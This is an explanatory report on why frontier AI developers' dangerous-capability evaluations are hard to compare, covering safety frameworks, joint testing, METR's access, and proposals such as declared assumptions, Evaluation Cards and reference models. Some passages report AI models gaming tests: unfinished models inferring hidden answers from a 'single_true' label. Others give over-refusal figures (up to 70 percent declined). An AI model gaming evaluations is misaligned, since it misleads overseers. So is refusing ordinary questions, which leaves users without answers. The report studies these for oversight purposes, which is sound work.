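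The comparison covers only what companies disclosed, and a company may have done work it didn't mention. OpenAI's report on GPT-5, for example, listed several techniques without specifying which tests used them. The models it covers are also out of date. In the Astra card, OpenAI combines five attempts in one cyber benchmark and gives results for both one and four attempts in another, which is more useful than either number alone.

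Some companies disclose very little about their safety tests. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (July 2025) counted more than ten biological and chemical evaluations for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and none for DeepSeek's R1.

Safety frameworks, which set out a company's general approach, only partly fill the gaps. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, with Anthropic highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8 percent. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so impossible criteria don't fully explain the low scores.

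The most relevant finding for comparability is that all 12 companies scored below 25 percent on defining their risk tolerance, the amount of risk they will accept. Many relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Several judged risk relative to their competitors, so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking its framework.

Stelling and colleagues scored whether companies had written commitments, not how good those commitments were or whether companies kept them. The scoring also involved subjective judgement, so a company with twice another's score doesn't necessarily test twice as well. Their December 2025 assessment predates Anthropic's rewritten policy of February 2026 and the new version of Google DeepMind's framework issued in April 2026.

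### Testing the same models

OpenAI and Anthropic tried a more direct comparison in 2025, when each ran some of its own safety tests on the other's public models. The tests mainly covered behaviour, such as flattery, deception and willingness to help with misuse. Each company relaxed some safeguards for the other's tests. In OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the questions, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more of them and made more mistakes. Which company did better depends on whether a refusal is considered worse than a wrong answer. OpenAI cautioned against exact comparisons because each company knew its own models much better than the other's.

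Government institutes have instead had several testers examine the same model. In November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a trial in which members of an international network tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge, several languages and its tendency to invent facts. A later exercise, in 2025, covered AI agents, including their cyber abilities. Joint tests help separate differences between testers from differences between models, much as regulators compared banks by having them assess the same hypothetical portfolios. But the models tested are now several generations old, and results on general knowledge are a poor guide to how testers would disagree when assessing weapons risks.

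Outside testers provide some newer comparisons. METR, for example, tests models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, and in its September 2026 card Anthropic describes METR's findings as consistent with its own assessment. An organisation that uses the same tasks and scoring for both companies can compare their models better than either company can alone.

These arrangements depend on the developers' cooperation. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR a version without safeguards, the model's unedited reasoning and a guide to setting up its harness. Under a confidentiality agreement, METR also needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post. METR says both understood this as a check for confidential information and that the review didn't change METR's conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information, and METR advises readers not to treat the evaluation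 as robust formal oversight.

### Remedies that make results easier to understand

One group of proposals would make results legible, so that a reader can see how a developer obtained a score and what it assumed. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, would require developers to publish and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, with outside experts reviewing the justifications. For existing models, they list three main assumptions:

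- The developer has considered every relevant way the model could cause harm.
- A model that fails the test tasks would also fail at the dangerous activity.
- The testers have brought out the model's abilities well enough.

On the 60-question biology test, a developer that relied on the raw score would have to declare that it counts refusals as inability to answer. A reviewer would object at once, because an attacker may get past the refusals.

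Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, go further and want development to stop if a developer can't justify its assumptions. But they believe that many of these assumptions can't be well justified today, especially for AI systems that act on their own. Applied strictly, their rule could therefore halt much of frontier AI development. A legislature that didn't want this could still require the declarations.

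STREAM, introduced in 2025, is a reporting standard for evaluations in developers' model reports, initially covering chemical and biological benchmarks. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a more ambitious system. It combines information about the test, the model and the settings of each run in one record, and flags missing details and conflicting results.

Reuel and colleagues applied the system to about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt template or the maximum answer length, was missing for 96.5 percent of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure. For 98.2 percent of the pairs of models and benchmarks, only one party had reported results. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the study's 5 percent limit in 51.9 percent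 of cases.

These figures cover all kinds of public benchmarks, so the rates for dangerous-capability tests may differ. They also include only what the system could extract automatically from existing sources. But half of the checked cases showed disagreement, which is a reason to distrust the great majority that were not checked.

Evaluation Cards leave out most decisions made before a test. Reuel and colleagues assign those decisions to separate registration systems. A card could therefore record that a developer used five attempts but not that it had planned to use ten. An evaluation plan filed before testing would record such decisions.

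### Remedies that make results comparable

A score of 40 percent on one company's test can't be compared with 60 percent on another's, even if both are perfectly documented, unless the tests have something in common.

The simplest option is a set of shared reference tasks. These partly exist already, since both OpenAI and Anthropic report results on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, two benchmarks of a model's ability to turn known software flaws into working attacks. For the results to be comparable, companies would also have to agree on the number of attempts, tools, time limits and scoring. OpenAI, for example, changed how it scored ExploitBench between its cards for GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, which slightly raised the results.

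Public tasks also become less useful over time. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested, so the benchmark can't distinguish it from a stronger model. OpenAI suspects that some of the flaws were in Astra's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. So OpenAI built a private version from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. A public body could do the same for all developers if it had the staff to keep replacing the tasks.

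Developers could also keep their own tests and run them on a common reference model, chosen by the regulator and available to everyone. The example below is invented.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model's score | 30% | 60% |
| New model's score | 45% | 70% |
| Difference | 15 points | 10 points |

Developer B's model appears more dangerous on raw scores, but B's test is apparently easier, because the reference model scored twice as high on it. Developer A's model is further ahead of the reference model. The size of the lead is only a rough guide, since 10 points near the top of a scale may represent more progress than 15 lower down. Testing a second, stronger reference model would give a better idea of the scale.

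The method fails if the reference model solves none of the tasks, which is likely on the hardest tests if regulators choose an old model. It also assumes that both tests measure the same ability. A developer could manipulate the comparison by eliciting the reference model's abilities more carefully than its own model's, which would shrink the difference. The regulator would therefore need to run the reference model itself or at least repeat some of the runs.

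Outsiders can expose such tricks by rerunning tests. But repeating a developer's test on the same model only checks reproducibility, which the EU's code already requires. To compare two developers, an outsider must run the same test on both companies' models, with enough access and time to elicit each one properly. If the outsider knows one model better, the comparison will be unfair, as it was in the 2025 exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic.

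| Remedy | Helps readers understand a result? | Helps them compare developers? |
|---|---|---|
| Declared assumptions | Yes | Only by revealing differences |
| STREAM and Evaluation Cards | Yes | Only by revealing differences |
| Shared reference tasks | Partly | Yes, if elicitation is equally good |
| Common reference model | Partly | Roughly, if the tests measure the same ability |
| Outsider repeats a developer's own test | Yes, by checking it | No |
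| Outsider runs one test on several companies' models | Partly | Yes, with equal access and skill |

### The case for different methods

If regulators required every developer to run the same test, a flaw in it could distort every company's results. OpenAI recently retired a test in which a model had to pick which one of five proteins would bind to a target. The number of correct answers was supposed to be hidden, but some unfinished versions of OpenAI's models inferred it from a label in the test software that included "single_true".

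Different tests of the same danger can also give conflicting results. Astra exceeded OpenAI's thresholds on three of the four tests for the High biological level, after adjustment for refusals, but scored 45 percent on the fourth, below the threshold of 54 percent. In that test, models look for errors in published laboratory procedures. If it had been the only official test, Astra would have seemed to fall short of the High level.

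Similarly, Astra achieved the highest score SecureBio had recorded on its virology test but scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on another SecureBio biology test (61.6 percent against 67.6 percent). A regulator that used only one of these tests could rank the two models wrongly for the danger it cared about.

Varied tests are especially useful for checking the assumption that a model can't do something dangerous if it fails the test tasks. Barnett and Thiergart note that this assumption fails if there is another way to cause the same harm. A second team with different tasks may find it. OpenAI's experts perhaps did so when they attacked hardened systems that Irregular's tests had not shown Astra could breach.

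A test can also be run with both common and individual methods. ARC Prize has decided to publish clearly labeled results from both harnesses. Readers can use the Standard figures to compare companies and the Provider Adapter figures to judge what a model can do at its best. Developers could report safety tests the same way, with one result under common conditions and another under the strongest elicitation they can manage.

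But variety also gives a developer more results to choose from. If OpenAI had wanted to avoid the High level, it could have published only the results of the laboratory-procedures test. Using different methods reveals what each one misses only if the developer commits in advance to publishing all the results.
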